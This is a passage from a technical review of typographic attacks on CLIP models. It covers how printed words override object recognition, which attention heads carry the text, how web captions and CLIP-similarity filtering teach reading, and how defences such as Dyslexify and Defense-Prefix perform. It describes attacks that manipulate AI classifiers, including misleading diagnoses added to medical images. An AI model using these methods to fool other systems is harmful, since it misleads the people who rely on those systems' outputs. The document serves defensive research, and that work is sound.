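Accuracy for the object rises gradually over the layers, while accuracy for the word stays low through the early layers and climbs steeply in the second half. Word accuracy exceeds 99% at the last layer in every model, so by then the class token encodes the printed word almost perfectly, whatever the image shows.

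Hufe and colleagues probed before and after each component within a layer. The attention blocks consistently raised probe accuracy, while the feed-forward networks tended to lower it. The number of dimensions needed to describe the class token followed roughly the same pattern in the Base model, with exceptions in its last layers. They therefore looked for the source of the written-word information among the attention heads.

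These probes examine only the class token, so the jump marks the point at which the word reaches that token. The image patches may well encode it earlier. Also, with 100 possible words in three fonts, a probe could score above 99% by recognising 100 letter patterns, even if nothing in the model connects those patterns to the words' meanings.

### The typographic attention score

To find the heads that carry the word, Hufe and colleagues measured how much of each head's attention goes to text. When the class token gathers information, head $i$ in layer $\ell$ gives every patch $t$ of image $x$ a weight $A^{*}_{i,\ell,t}(x)$. It also gives a weight to the class token itself, which the score leaves out. The typographic attention score is

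$$T_{i,\ell}=\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}}\frac{\sum_{t\in M}A^{*}_{i,\ell,t}(x)}{\sum_{t}A^{*}_{i,\ell,t}(x)},$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is a set of images and $M$ is the set of patches in the region with text. The lower sum runs over all patches. The fraction is the share of the head's patch attention that falls on text. Because the formula adds up these shares, one has to divide by the number of images to get an average between 0 and 1.

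The team took 10,000 photographs that contained little text and added words at the bottom centre, in the two lowest rows of patches. Most heads in the Base model showed no preference for that region. A few scored more than two standard deviations above the mean, all of them in the second half of the network. Accuracy for the written word began to rise steeply only after the layers that contain these heads.

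Because the words always sat in the same place, a head that favoured the bottom of every image would also have scored high. A further test makes this unlikely for the top-scoring head in the Base model, head 5 in layer 6. Hufe and colleagues compared the total weight this head gives to patches on ImageNet-100 images with and without words added at random positions. The weight was systematically higher with words. Its distribution over the unaltered images had two peaks, and when the team inspected the images in the higher peak, they found watermarks, copyright tags and other incidental text.

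The head's patch attention therefore works as a text detector, although it wasn't trained as one. Given one image with added words and one without, it ranks them correctly 88.7% of the time (an ROC-AUC of 0.887). A linear classifier trained on the same task reached an ROC-AUC of 1.0, but it had learned the peculiarities of the added words and classified many images with real-world text as having none. On images without text, the head seems to direct its attention to the class token, using it as what researchers call an attention sink.

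### Shifting attention between patches and class token

An attention head can attend to text without causing errors. Hufe and colleagues first assembled a set of suspect heads, which they call a circuit. They went through the heads from the highest score down and kept a head if switching it off improved accuracy on images with misleading words without lowering accuracy on plain images by more than about a percentage point. The circuits contained between 8 and 29 heads depending on the model, and the Base model's circuit contained 8 of its 144 heads.

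They then took manual control of these heads' attention sinks. For a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, they replaced each head's attention pattern with

$$A^{\alpha}_{i,\ell}=\left[\alpha,\;A^{*}_{i,\ell}\cdot\frac{1-\alpha}{\|A^{*}_{i,\ell}\|}\right].$$

The first entry, $\alpha$, is the weight on the class token, and the rest are the weights on the patches, rescaled to add up to $1-\alpha$. Suppose a head gives 0.6 to the class token, 0.1 to one patch and 0.3 to another. Setting $\alpha=0.4$ leaves 0.6 for the patches, so their weights become 0.15 and 0.45. The ratio between the patch weights stays the same, but more of the patches' content reaches the class token. At $\alpha=1$, these heads pass nothing from the patches to the class token.

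Hufe and colleagues varied $\alpha$ in steps of 0.1 on the images with misleading words and followed the model's probabilities for the object and for the written label. Raising $\alpha$ weakened the attack, and lowering it made the attack stronger. (A figure caption in the paper describes the effect of $\alpha$ the other way round, contrary to the equation and to the written results.)

This is good evidence that information about the written word travels from the patches to the class token through these heads, since the experiment changed only how much they pass on. The evidence that the team picked the right heads is weaker, because it chose them for their effect on the same kind of image. Two other results support the choice. Switching the circuits off also made the models more accurate on three sets of photographs with handwritten notes that the team had not used in the selection, and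 it made them worse at reading. On IIIT5K, a set of words cropped from photographs, the Base model's accuracy at picking the right word from a short list fell from 55.5% to 25.0%.

The largest model still picked the right word 54.5% of the time after the same treatment, down from 74.8%, so some information about the text evidently reaches its class token by other routes. The text also remains in the patch tokens, because the intervention changes only what the heads write to the class token. This matters for chat models such as LLaVA, whose language model receives the patch features.

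Chat models also have text-reading heads in the language model. *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* (2025) identifies such heads in Qwen2-VL and InternVL2 with an attention-based score, and finds that they differ from the heads that retrieve facts from long typed text, for instance by being less sparse. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) scores each head by how strongly its output alone points to the correct word just before the model transcribes it. The intuition is that some heads fetch the word from the image tokens, much as CLIP's heads fetch it for the class token.

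### Separating writing from pictures in the embedding

Another approach leaves the encoder unchanged and works on its output. In *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) asked whether some directions in the embedding space represent the text written in an image and others represent what the image depicts. They looked for a matrix $W$ that projects CLIP's 512-dimensional embeddings to fewer dimensions, then compared images and texts in the projected space.

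They built training examples from ImageNet photographs, each consisting of the photograph, its class label, a random string of letters, an image of that string on a white background, and the photograph with the string printed on it. Half the strings were English words and half were nonsense. One projection, which they called "forget to spell", minimised

$$L_{\text{forget}} = L_{\text{picture}} - L_{\text{writing}} + \gamma\,\|\mathbb{I}-WW^{\top}\|.$$

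The first term is small when items that share a picture end up close together, for example a photograph and its class label. The second is small when items that share a string end up close together, so subtracting it pushes them apart. The last term keeps $W$ close to orthogonal, meaning that $W$ selects perpendicular directions without stretching them. A second projection, "learn to spell", swapped the signs of the first two terms. The final versions used only some of the individual losses in each group.

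The table gives accuracy in percent for CLIP's ViT-B/32. The first two rows are for zero-shot classification into ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and the last two are for finding the right string among 20,258.

| Task | Original CLIP | Forget to spell | Learn to spell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the object in a photograph | 56.7 | 50.4 | 0.2 |
| Name the object with a string printed over it | 33.0 | 40.6 | 0.1 |
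| Match an image of an English word to the word | 76.3 | 1.4 | 91.9 |
| Match an image of a nonsense string to the string | 61.9 | 0.1 | 88.2 |

Each projection is only a single linear map, yet it separates reading from visual recognition well. "Learn to spell" needed only 64 dimensions and read text better than the full embedding, but lost almost all knowledge of what photographs show. "Forget to spell", with 256 dimensions, lost almost all ability to read. Materzyńska and colleagues also photographed 20 objects with 8 different misleading notes, for 180 images in total. CLIP named the object correctly in 49.4% of them, and the "forget to spell" version did so in 77.2%, although it was trained only on digitally printed text.

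The method doesn't separate the two completely. "Forget to spell" lowered accuracy on clean photographs by 6 percentage points, and printed strings still lowered it by another 10. When the team used the projection to steer an image generator, some of the pictures still contained letters or a text-like texture. Without the orthogonality term, accuracy on clean photographs fell to 12.9%, so a projection that only removes whatever correlates with text would also remove most of the visual information CLIP encodes.

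The projection shows that writing and pictures are still largely distinguishable in the finished embedding. Because it acts on that embedding, it can't show where in the network the two come together or which heads are involved. CLIP makes mistakes with labelled apples because it compares the whole embedding with each class description, and the written part of the embedding counts as much as the rest.

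### Words or letter patterns?

CLIP matched most of the nonsense strings in the table to their typed versions, although it cannot have learned the meaning of a string like "vfnpcd". *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports the same for the made-up word "zarp" in a version of the Stroop test, where CLIP treated it as a valid colour because it appeared in the image. The results of that test depended largely on legibility. At a readable font size of 48 points, CLIP matched the image to the written colour word in 97% of cases and to the ink colour in 13% (the study scored the two separately). When the contrast was too low to make out the word, CLIP favoured the ink colour over the word every time.

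The standard attack can work by matching letters alone. If the note reads "iPod" and one of the candidate classes is "iPod", the image encoder only has to produce an embedding close to the text encoder's embedding of that string, without any link to what an iPod looks like. *Dyslexify* also printed the names of candidate classes, so none of its tests can distinguish heads that pass on a word's meaning from heads that pass on its spelling. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) make the related objection that *Dyslexify* doesn't verify what the attended patches encode.

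Attacks by association are more informative. Since "meow" often produces the label "Siamese cat", something in the encoder must link the string to cats. Goh and colleagues compared the activations for pictures of different words and found further signs that the model processes both meaning and appearance. The nearest neighbours of "France" included "French" and "Paris", which are related in meaning, but also "Francis" and "Pairs", which only look similar. Those of "xbox" included both "Nintendo" and "Lightbox". One neuron seemed to respond to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. The model could also recognise that text was in Arabic or Chinese script, but the team found no case of it mapping a word in a non-Latin script to its meaning.

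Tests on whole sentences provide some evidence that CLIP's image features capture the meaning of written text. Radford and colleagues rendered film-review sentences as images and trained a linear classifier on CLIP's features to tell positive sentences from negative ones. The classifier reached 80.5% accuracy, which would be hard to do from letter shapes alone, though recognizing words like "terrible" could account for much of that accuracy.

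It is more doubtful that the written word and the pictured object share a representation. Materzyńska and colleagues used the image encoder alone to match photographs to images of the written class names. This gave 10.6% accuracy on ImageNet, about a hundred times better than chance but far below the 56.7% with typed names. *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models* (2025) likewise finds that models match captions rendered as images to typed captions much better than to the corresponding photographs, where they succeed less than 10% of the time. One reason it suggests is that the contrastive loss never compares two images directly.

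*Language-biased image classification* (2022) reaches a more negative conclusion after comparing CLIP's internal features for images with and without superimposed words. The words shifted the label as expected, but they did not selectively move the features towards those of the category they named, as they should if the encoder represented the word "cat" like a picture of a cat. This seems hard to reconcile with the Spider-Man neuron. A possible explanation is that Goh and colleagues singled out individual neurons that respond to both words and pictures, whereas the feature comparison also covers everything else the encoder represents about an image, which can still differ greatly between the two.

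Part of the disagreement may come from differences in layer depth. Wang and Ma (2025), in *Textural or Textual*, tested pairs of words that share a meaning but look different, and pairs that look alike but differ in meaning. In the later layers, the model got better at distinguishing meanings, but mostly because it got better at distinguishing spellings. Clear differences in meaning emerged only in the final block.

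Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, found a similar order in a CLIP-type model with about a billion parameters. At each layer, they trained a classifier on photographs of objects and tested it on pictures of the objects' names, and vice versa. Recognition of objects in photographs improved steeply from about 40% of the way through the network, and recognition of printed words from about 60%. Transfer between photographs and printed words began to rise noticeably only after 90%. Two models of similar size trained only on images showed almost no transfer at any depth.

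They also checked whether spelling could explain the transfer. For 90 object names, they found an unrelated word that differed by one letter, such as "house" for "horse". They then compared the photograph's cosine similarity to a picture of the right word with its similarity to a picture of the lookalike. The two were about equally similar to the photograph in the early and middle layers, and the right word was more similar only in the deepest layers.

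The heads that Hufe and colleagues identified first appear around the middle of the network, well before the layers where Karki and colleagues see words connect with objects. The heads may therefore pass on something close to spelling, and the last layers may attach a meaning to it. But nobody has tested this in a single model, and Karki and colleagues note that their probes measure what information is accessible at each layer, not how the model uses it.

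## Why web image-text data teaches a model to read

CLIP learns to read because web captions often repeat words that are visible in their images, even though its training includes no explicit reading task. If a photograph of a book cover has the book's title as its caption, a model that recognises the letters can match the image to the caption without learning anything about the illustration.

### Reading as a way to match captions

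The contrastive loss rewards any feature that helps distinguish an image's caption from the others in the batch. If a batch contains twenty book covers, their shape and layout suggest that each belongs with some book title, but only the printed words identify which one.

In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues define a parrot caption as one that repeats words from its image. To measure how much those words contribute to a match, they used OpenAI's ViT-B/32 to compute the similarity between LAION-2B images and their captions. The average was 0.336 for images containing text, and it fell to 0.299 when the team painted over only the words that also occur in the caption. Painting over areas that matched the position of text in other images left it at 0.334, so damage to the picture explains almost none of the drop. At a logit scale of 100, losing 0.035 cuts the caption's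 odds against any rival caption by a factor of about 30.

A minority of images scored higher without their text. A watermark or a name on a bag is usually unrelated to the caption and only moves the embedding away from it.

*Less is More* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found the same incentive in the loss. The team trained CLIP-type models at Apple on 1.1 billion image-text pairs, about 40% of which had text in the image. These models had clearly lower loss on batches from the full dataset than on batches of text-free images. A model trained only on text-free images instead had lower loss on the text-free batches.

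### How often captions repeat the image

Lin and colleagues ran a text-recognition model over nearly all of LAION-2B and compared the words it found with the captions. For each pair they computed the share of caption words that appear in the image:

$$\text{CoTR}=\frac{|W_{\text{caption}}\cap W_{\text{image}}|}{|W_{\text{caption}}|},$$

where $W_{\text{caption}}$ and $W_{\text{image}}$ are the sets of words in the caption and in the image. A wine bottle that has "vintage" on its label and "vintage wine" as its caption gets 1/2. Because the text-recognition model misspells some words, the team also counted approximate matches. They repeated the exercise on two other web datasets.

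| Dataset | Images containing text | Caption words in the image, exact | Caption words in the image, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B | 54.6% | 15.4% | 30.5% |
| Conceptual 12M | 37.1% | 6.2% | 16.8% |
| Multimodal C4 | 50.2% | 2.9% | 5.8% |

The paper's headline figure, that about 30% of caption words appear in the images, therefore comes from approximate matching. By exact matching, 664 million images, a third of the dataset, share at least one word with their caption. The rates for Multimodal C4 are low mostly because its texts are much longer.

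In *T-MARS*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023) sorted 500 LAION image-caption pairs by hand, with similar results. In 46.7% of them, the caption matched the picture and the image contained no text. In another 9.8%, the caption matched the picture but the image also contained unrelated text, such as a website's name. Both the picture and the text matched the caption in 19.1%, and only the text did in 20.7%. In the remaining 3.7%, neither matched, often because the original image had gone missing.

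This repetition is less surprising given how websites use captions. Most web captions are alt text, the description a web page attaches to an image. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) notes that search engines rely on this text, so many site owners write it to help people find their pages rather than to describe the picture. For a book, a poster or a packaged product, the most useful search term is probably the name printed on it.

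### What models learn from parrot captions

Lin and colleagues trained small CLIP models from scratch on different subsets of LAION-2B, keeping everything else the same. With 12 million pairs and a ResNet-50 image encoder, a random subset gave 36.0% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. A subset with no text in its images gave 40.9%, and a subset in which every image contained text gave 12.9%. The models trained on images with text were the best at matching pictures of words to the typed words.

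Text in the image does much less harm when the caption doesn't repeat it. A second comparison used subsets of 3 million pairs in which every image contained text and only the overlap with the caption varied. Accuracy was 19.3% with no overlap, close to the 20.4% for a random subset of the same size. It was 3.1% when at least 30% of the caption's words appeared in the image, and 1.2% when all of them did.

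Maini and colleagues added image-text pairs, one type at a time, to 180,000 captioned ImageNet photographs and measured the change in accuracy on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Pairs whose caption matched the picture had a value of +0.23 per million added. Adding text to the image made little difference, with values of +0.24 for unrelated text and +0.27 for text that repeated the caption. Pairs whose caption matched only the text in the image had a value of −0.89, about as bad as mislabelled pairs at −0.80. The team made these examples artificially by printing captions on photographs, so the values are more useful for ranking the types of pairs than for estimating their effects in real web data.

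### How similarity filtering favours text

Curators usually clean noisy web pairs by scoring each one with an existing CLIP model and discarding those below a threshold. LAION's curators used OpenAI's CLIP, with a minimum similarity of 0.28 for LAION-2B. A model that can already read gives high scores to parrot captions, so the filter keeps more of them, and the next model learns to read from the filtered data. *ReSpec* (2025) points out that data chosen this way resembles the scoring model's own training data.

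The similarity scores fit this account. In LAION-2B, images with text score higher on average than images without (0.336 against 0.322), and text dominates the 5% of pairs that score highest. Lin and colleagues also sorted pairs by how much the similarity fell when they removed all text from the image, and trained a ResNet-50 model on 3 million pairs from each group:

| Fall in similarity after removing the text | Mean similarity before removal | ImageNet accuracy of the new model |
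|---|---|---|
| None (it rose) | 0.319 | 18.1% |
| 0 or more | 0.339 | 12.6% |
| 0.1 or more | 0.351 | 4.1% |
| 0.2 or more | 0.360 | 1.7% |
| 0.3 or more | 0.376 | 0.9% |

Among these groups, the higher the similarity score, the worse the data. A stricter threshold would remove the most useful group first.

Conceptual 12M, which was built with hand-written rules and no CLIP model, has less than half as many exactly repeated words as LAION-2B, but the two datasets also differ in other ways. Westerhoff and colleagues provide a better comparison. They used their photographs of objects beside handwritten notes to test ten ViT-B/16 models that the OpenCLIP team had trained on different data. Six of the datasets are selections from CommonPool, the raw web collection of the data-filtering benchmark DataComp, and a seventh is CommonPool itself.

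| Training data | Clean accuracy | With handwritten word |
|---|---|---|
| CommonPool, captions related to ImageNet classes | 98.4% | 91.8% |
| CommonPool, images related to ImageNet classes | 98.5% | 91.0% |
| CommonPool, basic quality rules | 98.6% | 90.1% |
| CommonPool, unfiltered | 98.0% | 88.7% |
| CommonPool, DataComp's combined filter | 98.2% | 80.1% |
| CommonPool, LAION's filter | 97.6% | 79.2% |
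| CommonPool, highest CLIP similarity | 98.5% | 71.2% |
| LAION-2B | 98.7% | 69.2% |
| LAION-400M | 98.7% | 69.0% |
| Larger CommonPool, DataComp's combined filter | 99.1% | 68.4% |

The first seven models each saw about a billion examples, so their scores are comparable. The three filters that use CLIP similarity, including DataComp's combined filter, all made the model easier to fool, while the three that don't use it made it slightly harder to fool. The LAION-2B model saw about 34 billion examples, so its low score may partly reflect longer training.

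The largest drop, from 88.7% to 71.2%, came from filtering with scores from OpenAI's ViT-L/14, which is itself among the models most easily fooled by written words. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that the filter appears to pass this weakness on. They are probably right, but similarity filtering also improves models in general, and on a smaller DataComp pool it raised ImageNet accuracy from 17.6% to 27.3%. Some of the drop may therefore occur because the better-trained model reads better, regardless of how much of its data contains text.

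With a larger architecture, ViT-L/14, and more data, CLIP filtering again lowered accuracy under attack, from 74.7% to 57.6% for handwritten words. LAION's filter barely changed that figure (74.9%), but it lowered accuracy for digital words from 68.6% to 59.1%. Handwritten notes also lowered the unfiltered model's accuracy by 25 points, so ordinary web data teaches a model to read even without filtering.

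OpenAI's models are further evidence that filtering is not the only cause. OpenAI collected its image-text pairs by matching text to a list of queries and had no earlier CLIP to score them with, yet its ViT-B/16 scores only 39.7% on the handwritten photographs. The same architecture trained on MetaCLIP, an open reproduction of OpenAI's dataset, scores 58.7 to 60.8%, also below the LAION models. The queries included article names, so they may favour images captioned with titles and names, but outsiders cannot check this because OpenAI never released the dataset.

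One result from Lin and colleagues seems to conflict with this ranking. On pictures of single words, the average similarity between the picture and the typed word is 0.368 for the LAION-2B model and 0.317 for OpenAI's, and they conclude that the LAION-2B model has the stronger bias towards text. But OpenAI's models are easier to fool with a note beside an object. Similarity on a blank background doesn't measure how much a word influences a model when an object is also in the picture, and the similarity scales of two separately trained models may differ.

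### Filtering out pairs matched only by text

The simplest remedy is to drop every image that contains text. Cao and colleagues did this with their 1.1 billion pairs, leaving about 690 million. With the same number of training steps, ImageNet accuracy rose from 68.7% to 70.8%, while training on a random sample of about 700 million pairs gave 68.2%. On ImageNet images with the name of an easily confused class written across them, accuracy rose from 35.7% to 68.8%. Blurring the text instead of dropping the images helped less.

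Dropping them all also discards useful pictures, such as the wine bottle with "vintage" on its label. T-MARS (Text Masking and Re-Scoring) tries to keep those:

1. Find the regions of the image that contain text. The method doesn't need to read the text, which makes it about ten times cheaper than matching words to the caption.
2. Fill each region with the average colour of the surrounding pixels.
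3. Compute the similarity between the masked image and the original caption with an existing CLIP model.
4. Discard the half of the pairs with the lowest scores, or those below a fixed threshold, and train on the original images of the rest.

Maini and colleagues trained ResNet-50 models on 64 million LAION pairs and other models on DataComp's pool of 128 million pairs, then compared their zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. Within each pool, every model saw the same number of examples.

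| Filter | LAION, 64 million | DataComp, 128 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3% | 17.6% |
| Highest CLIP similarity | 25.7% | 27.3% |
| Remove images whose text overlaps the caption | 29.1% | 29.4% |
| T-MARS | 32.5% | 33.0% |

Similarity filtering helped on the raw pool but not on LAION, which had already gone through such a filter.

Of the 500 hand-sorted pairs, T-MARS removed 95 of the 103 in which only the text matched the caption, 50 of the 96 in which both text and picture matched, and 76 of the 234 in which only the picture matched. The masked score still comes from a CLIP model, so T-MARS inherits that model's other biases. It also keeps images whose text repeats the caption, as long as the picture matches, so a model trained on the filtered data still has some incentive to read. Maini and colleagues designed T-MARS to improve accuracy on ordinary images, not resistance to typographic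 attacks.

Similarity scores have remained popular for filtering. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) tests filtering by how informative each caption is and finds that it does not beat the plain similarity score. *Effective pruning of web-scale datasets based on complexity of concept clusters* (2024) notes that images with text tend to have high similarity scores, so a text filter and a similarity filter work against each other. *TuringViT* (2026) describes a newer pipeline that also checks how well a caption distinguishes its image from others. The goal is captions grounded in the picture, but a printed title identifies an image very well, so this check alone would probably keep many parrot captions.

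### What a model loses when it cannot read

Signs, labels and documents are part of what people want models to understand, and Cao and colleagues concede that their filtered model may lose the ability to read them. They argue that reading is a different problem and belongs in a separate module. Lin and colleagues measured the cost by training BLIP, an image-text model that can also write captions and answer questions, on 3 million pairs of each kind:

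| Task | Random pairs | Only images with text | Only images without text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about text in images (TextVQA) | 15.4 | 19.1 | 13.7 |
| Captions that mention visible text (TextCaps) | 53.7 | 92.1 | 41.5 |
| Finding the image for a TextCaps caption | 56.3 | 70.1 | 31.8 |
| Finding the image for an ordinary caption (COCO) | 48.9 | 42.9 | 50.0 |

The captioning row shows scores for agreement with human captions, and the other rows show percentages. Removing text raised the captioning score by one point on ordinary photographs but lowered it by 24 when the caption depended on reading. More parrot captions did not always improve reading. TextVQA accuracy peaked at 21.1% for pairs whose similarity dropped by at least 0.2 when their text was removed, and fell to 18.4% for pairs with a drop of at least 0.3.

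Image generators also need examples of legible text. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) keeps images with almost no text and images with large, clear text, and drops those in between. Only about 4,000 of the 35.9 million images that passed this step had large, clear text.

Image encoders can learn to read without captions. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, trained encoders on two billion web images without their captions, then connected each frozen encoder to a language model and tested it on questions about images. On questions about text and charts, an image-only encoder with two billion parameters scored 26.8%, against 36.1% for a CLIP model of the same size trained on the same images with captions. Restricting the image-only training to pictures that contain text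 raised the score to 33.2%. Restricting it to charts, tables and documents, which made up 1.3% of the data, raised it to 40.4%.

An image encoder trained without captions has no paired text encoder, so it can't match a printed word to a typed class name until someone connects it to language. In CLIP's training, parrot captions, which repeat the text shown in an image, provide that connection.

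## Defences against typographic attacks and what they cost

Defences against typographic attacks can change the training data, the finished model, or the input image. Filtering the training data means training a new model, so most defences start from a finished one and reduce the influence of written words on its answers. This usually also weakens the model's ability to read, and how much that matters depends on the task.

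### Changing the weights or the class descriptions

In 2022, Ilharco and colleagues introduced PAINT, along with the 110 photographs of the same name. As Lu and colleagues describe it, the method fine-tunes a CLIP-type model on a task it does badly and then interpolates between the original weights $\theta_0$ and the fine-tuned weights $\theta_1$:

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1.$$

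Fine-tuning on a narrow task can damage abilities that the task doesn't use. A small $\alpha$ keeps the model close to the original, so the aim is to choose a value that preserves most of the improvement and most of the old abilities. The result is a CLIP model with no extra parts, but making it requires access to the weights.

Defense-Prefix (Azuma and Matsui, 2023) leaves both encoders unchanged and puts one learned token in front of each class name, so that "a photo of a dog" becomes "a photo of a [token] dog". Training on images with misleading words adjusts only this token. The token changes the class embeddings, presumably so that they match pictures of a dog better than the letters "dog", but the image embedding still contains the written word. Chat models can't use the token because they don't compare images with a list of class names.

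Hufe and colleagues trained Defense-Prefix for OpenCLIP's Large model and tested it on three sets of photographs with handwritten notes. Accuracy rose from 54.4% to 62.2% on RTA-100, from 61.8% to 71.8% on PAINT, and from 50.6% to 82.8% on the set from Materzyńska and colleagues. Accuracy on plain ImageNet-100 images rose by 1.9 points, probably because the training images came from the same classes. It fell by 3.4 points on a dataset of aircraft types, so the Defense-Prefix token doesn't transfer perfectly to classes it wasn't trained on.

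### Switching off the heads that read

The search with which Hufe and colleagues picked out CLIP's text-reading heads also gives a defence, Dyslexify, which leaves those heads switched off. It needs no gradients and changes no weights. The search has two rules for stopping:

1. Rank all heads by typographic attention score.
2. Take the next head on the list and switch it off together with those already chosen, by setting its contribution to the class token to zero.
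3. Measure accuracy on images with misleading words. If it hasn't improved, skip the head. After ten skips in a row, stop.
4. Measure accuracy on plain images. If it is at least one percentage point below that of the original model, stop without adding the head. Otherwise keep the head and return to step 2.

The one-point limit applies to all chosen heads together. The search stops at the first head that breaks the limit, so it never tests heads further down the list, some of which might have reduced accuracy less when removed.

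Hufe and colleagues ran the search on the training images of ImageNet-100 and tested the resulting models on other images. The table shows accuracy in percent, and signed values are changes in percentage points. The blurring column shows unmodified models tested on images in which a text detector located the words and a filter blurred them. The last column shows results on IIIT5K, the set of cropped words.

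| OpenCLIP model | Plain images | Misleading words, no defence | Misleading words, Dyslexify | Misleading words, text blurred | Word recognition with Dyslexify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | +0.6 | 46.9 | 66.8 | 68.5 | −30.5 |
| Large | −0.2 | 51.9 | 72.2 | 75.1 | −30.3 |
| Huge | −0.3 | 54.1 | 75.3 | 80.0 | −12.2 |
| Giant | −0.7 | 46.7 | 68.8 | 79.6 | −13.7 |
| bigG | −0.3 | 61.9 | 78.6 | 80.8 | −20.4 |

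Dyslexify raises accuracy under attack by 17 to 22 points, recovering 60 to 73% of the accuracy lost to the misleading words. On photographs with handwritten notes, it gains 9 to 31 points. Accuracy without an attack stays within a point of the original model's on nearly every dataset. The largest losses are 1.7 points on aircraft types and 1.2 points on food, both for the Large model.

A reviewer suggested the blurring baseline, which beats Dyslexify for all five models and changes plain accuracy by no more than 0.3 points. The team objects that blurring adds work for every image, whereas switching off heads adds none once the search is over, and that blurring doesn't help explain the model. Both objections are fair, but someone who only wants a robust classifier has good reason to start with the blur. The comparison covers only digitally printed words in three standard fonts, which a text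 detector probably finds more easily than handwriting on a crumpled note.

Dyslexify suits tasks in which text in the image carries no useful information, such as diagnosing skin lesions. Hufe and colleagues tested it on WhyLesionCLIP, which builds on OpenCLIP's Large model, by adding misleading diagnoses to the images as text. On a melanoma dataset, the added text lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and Dyslexify raised it to 81.4%. On HAM10k, a harder dataset with seven diagnoses, accuracy fell from 35.7% to 19.5% and recovered only to 24.4%. On images without added text, the defence changed accuracy by between −0.3 and +4.5 points across four datasets. These results come from an experiment and are not evidence that anyone has attacked such a model in a clinic.

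The team also found that the class token of a related X-ray model encodes added words more strongly. They suggest that the model learned to read from markers such as the printed "R" common in X-ray images, which would mean that even specialised medical data can teach a model to read.

### Finding the heads without labels

Dyslexify needs labelled images and repeats its accuracy test for every candidate head. On one GPU, the search took about an hour for the Base model and almost seven hours for the Huge model, although Hufe and colleagues report finding nearly the same heads with far fewer images. Dyslexify also ranks heads by attention alone, without checking what they pass on.

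Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, measure what a head passes on without training anything. They draw random directions $\mathbf{u}$ in the space of the head's output. For each direction, let $a_j$ be the weight that the class token gives to patch $j$, and let $V_j(\mathbf{u})$ be the component along $\mathbf{u}$ of what the head copies from that patch. The head's output along $\mathbf{u}$ is then $F(\mathbf{u})=\sum_j a_j V_j(\mathbf{u})$, and the influence of patch $j$ on it is

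$$g_j(\mathbf{u})=a_j\,\big(V_j(\mathbf{u})-F(\mathbf{u})\big).$$

This is the rate at which $F(\mathbf{u})$ changes as the head attends more to patch $j$. Suppose a text patch has weight 0.25 and component 5, and a background patch has weight 0.75 and component 1. Then $F$ is 2, the text patch has influence $0.25\times 3=0.75$, and the background patch has influence −0.75. From the attention weights alone, the head would seem to respond mainly to the background.

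The team pastes words along the margins of unlabelled images, so the location of the text is known. For each head they compute

$$\text{nTAS}=\frac{g_{\text{text}}}{g_{\text{text}}+g_{\text{rest}}},$$

where $g_{\text{text}}$ and $g_{\text{rest}}$ are the average positive influence of the patches with and without text. They average the score over all images and random directions, and by default select heads more than one standard deviation above the mean of their layer. The search covers the last fifth of the layers, uses 1,280 images and takes between 8 and 46 seconds per model.

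The paper justifies using random directions by calculating how many it takes for at least one to align with a concept such as written text. But the score averages over all the directions, so it doesn't depend on finding one that aligns. This may be why accuracy varied by less than half a point over four random seeds for most models and datasets.

Liu and colleagues also developed a method that finds the heads without adding text to the images. They train a sparse dictionary, a small network that rewrites each head's output as a combination of a few learned features. They then collect the images that activate each feature most and compute the average cosine similarity between them, which they call the clarity score. A feature for mallards scores high because its images are similar, while a feature for text scores low because it responds to images with little else in common, such as a book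 cover, a shop sign and a watermarked landscape. Heads with low average scores are likely to be text-reading heads.

The clarity score needs a varied set of images. When the team added the same five words to the images used for scoring, the score's correlation with each head's measured effect fell from 0.61 to 0.17 for the Base model and from 0.28 to zero for the Huge model. The shared words had made CLIP treat unrelated images as similar, which is another form of the vulnerability that typographic attacks exploit.

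Switching heads off permanently also affects images without any text. Liu and colleagues therefore added a gate. For each selected head $i$ and image $x$, they compute the length $\varphi_i(x)$ of the vector the head adds to the class token, and switch the head off only if

$$\frac{\varphi_i(x)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}>\theta,$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of $\varphi_i$ on images without text. The gate costs very little because the model computes almost everything it needs anyway. It isn't entirely label-free, since the team chose $\theta$ to maximise accuracy on labelled images with misleading text.

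The table compares average accuracy in percent over the same five OpenCLIP models. The Dyslexify figures come from Hufe and colleagues, who used more data in their search than Liu's team did when rerunning the method.

| Defence | Plain ImageNet-100 | RTA-100 | Materzyńska photographs | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
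| Dyslexify | 81.0 | 68.5 | 70.7 | 72.2 |
| Random directions | 81.0 | 71.7 | 78.7 | 74.7 |
| Clarity score | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 |
| Clarity score with gate | 81.4 | 67.7 | 76.8 | 68.4 |
| Dictionary with nTAS and gate | 81.2 | 69.4 | 73.0 | 70.5 |

Dyslexify and the random directions reduce accuracy on plain images by the same amount, so they are the easiest pair to compare. The random directions are 3.2 points better on RTA-100, 8.0 on the Materzyńska photographs and 2.5 on PAINT. The last two sets are small, and 2.5 points on PAINT is about three photographs per model. The dictionary results for the Materzyńska photographs are harder to compare, because the undefended models scored 45.6% in the dictionary paper and 51.3% in the paper on random directions.

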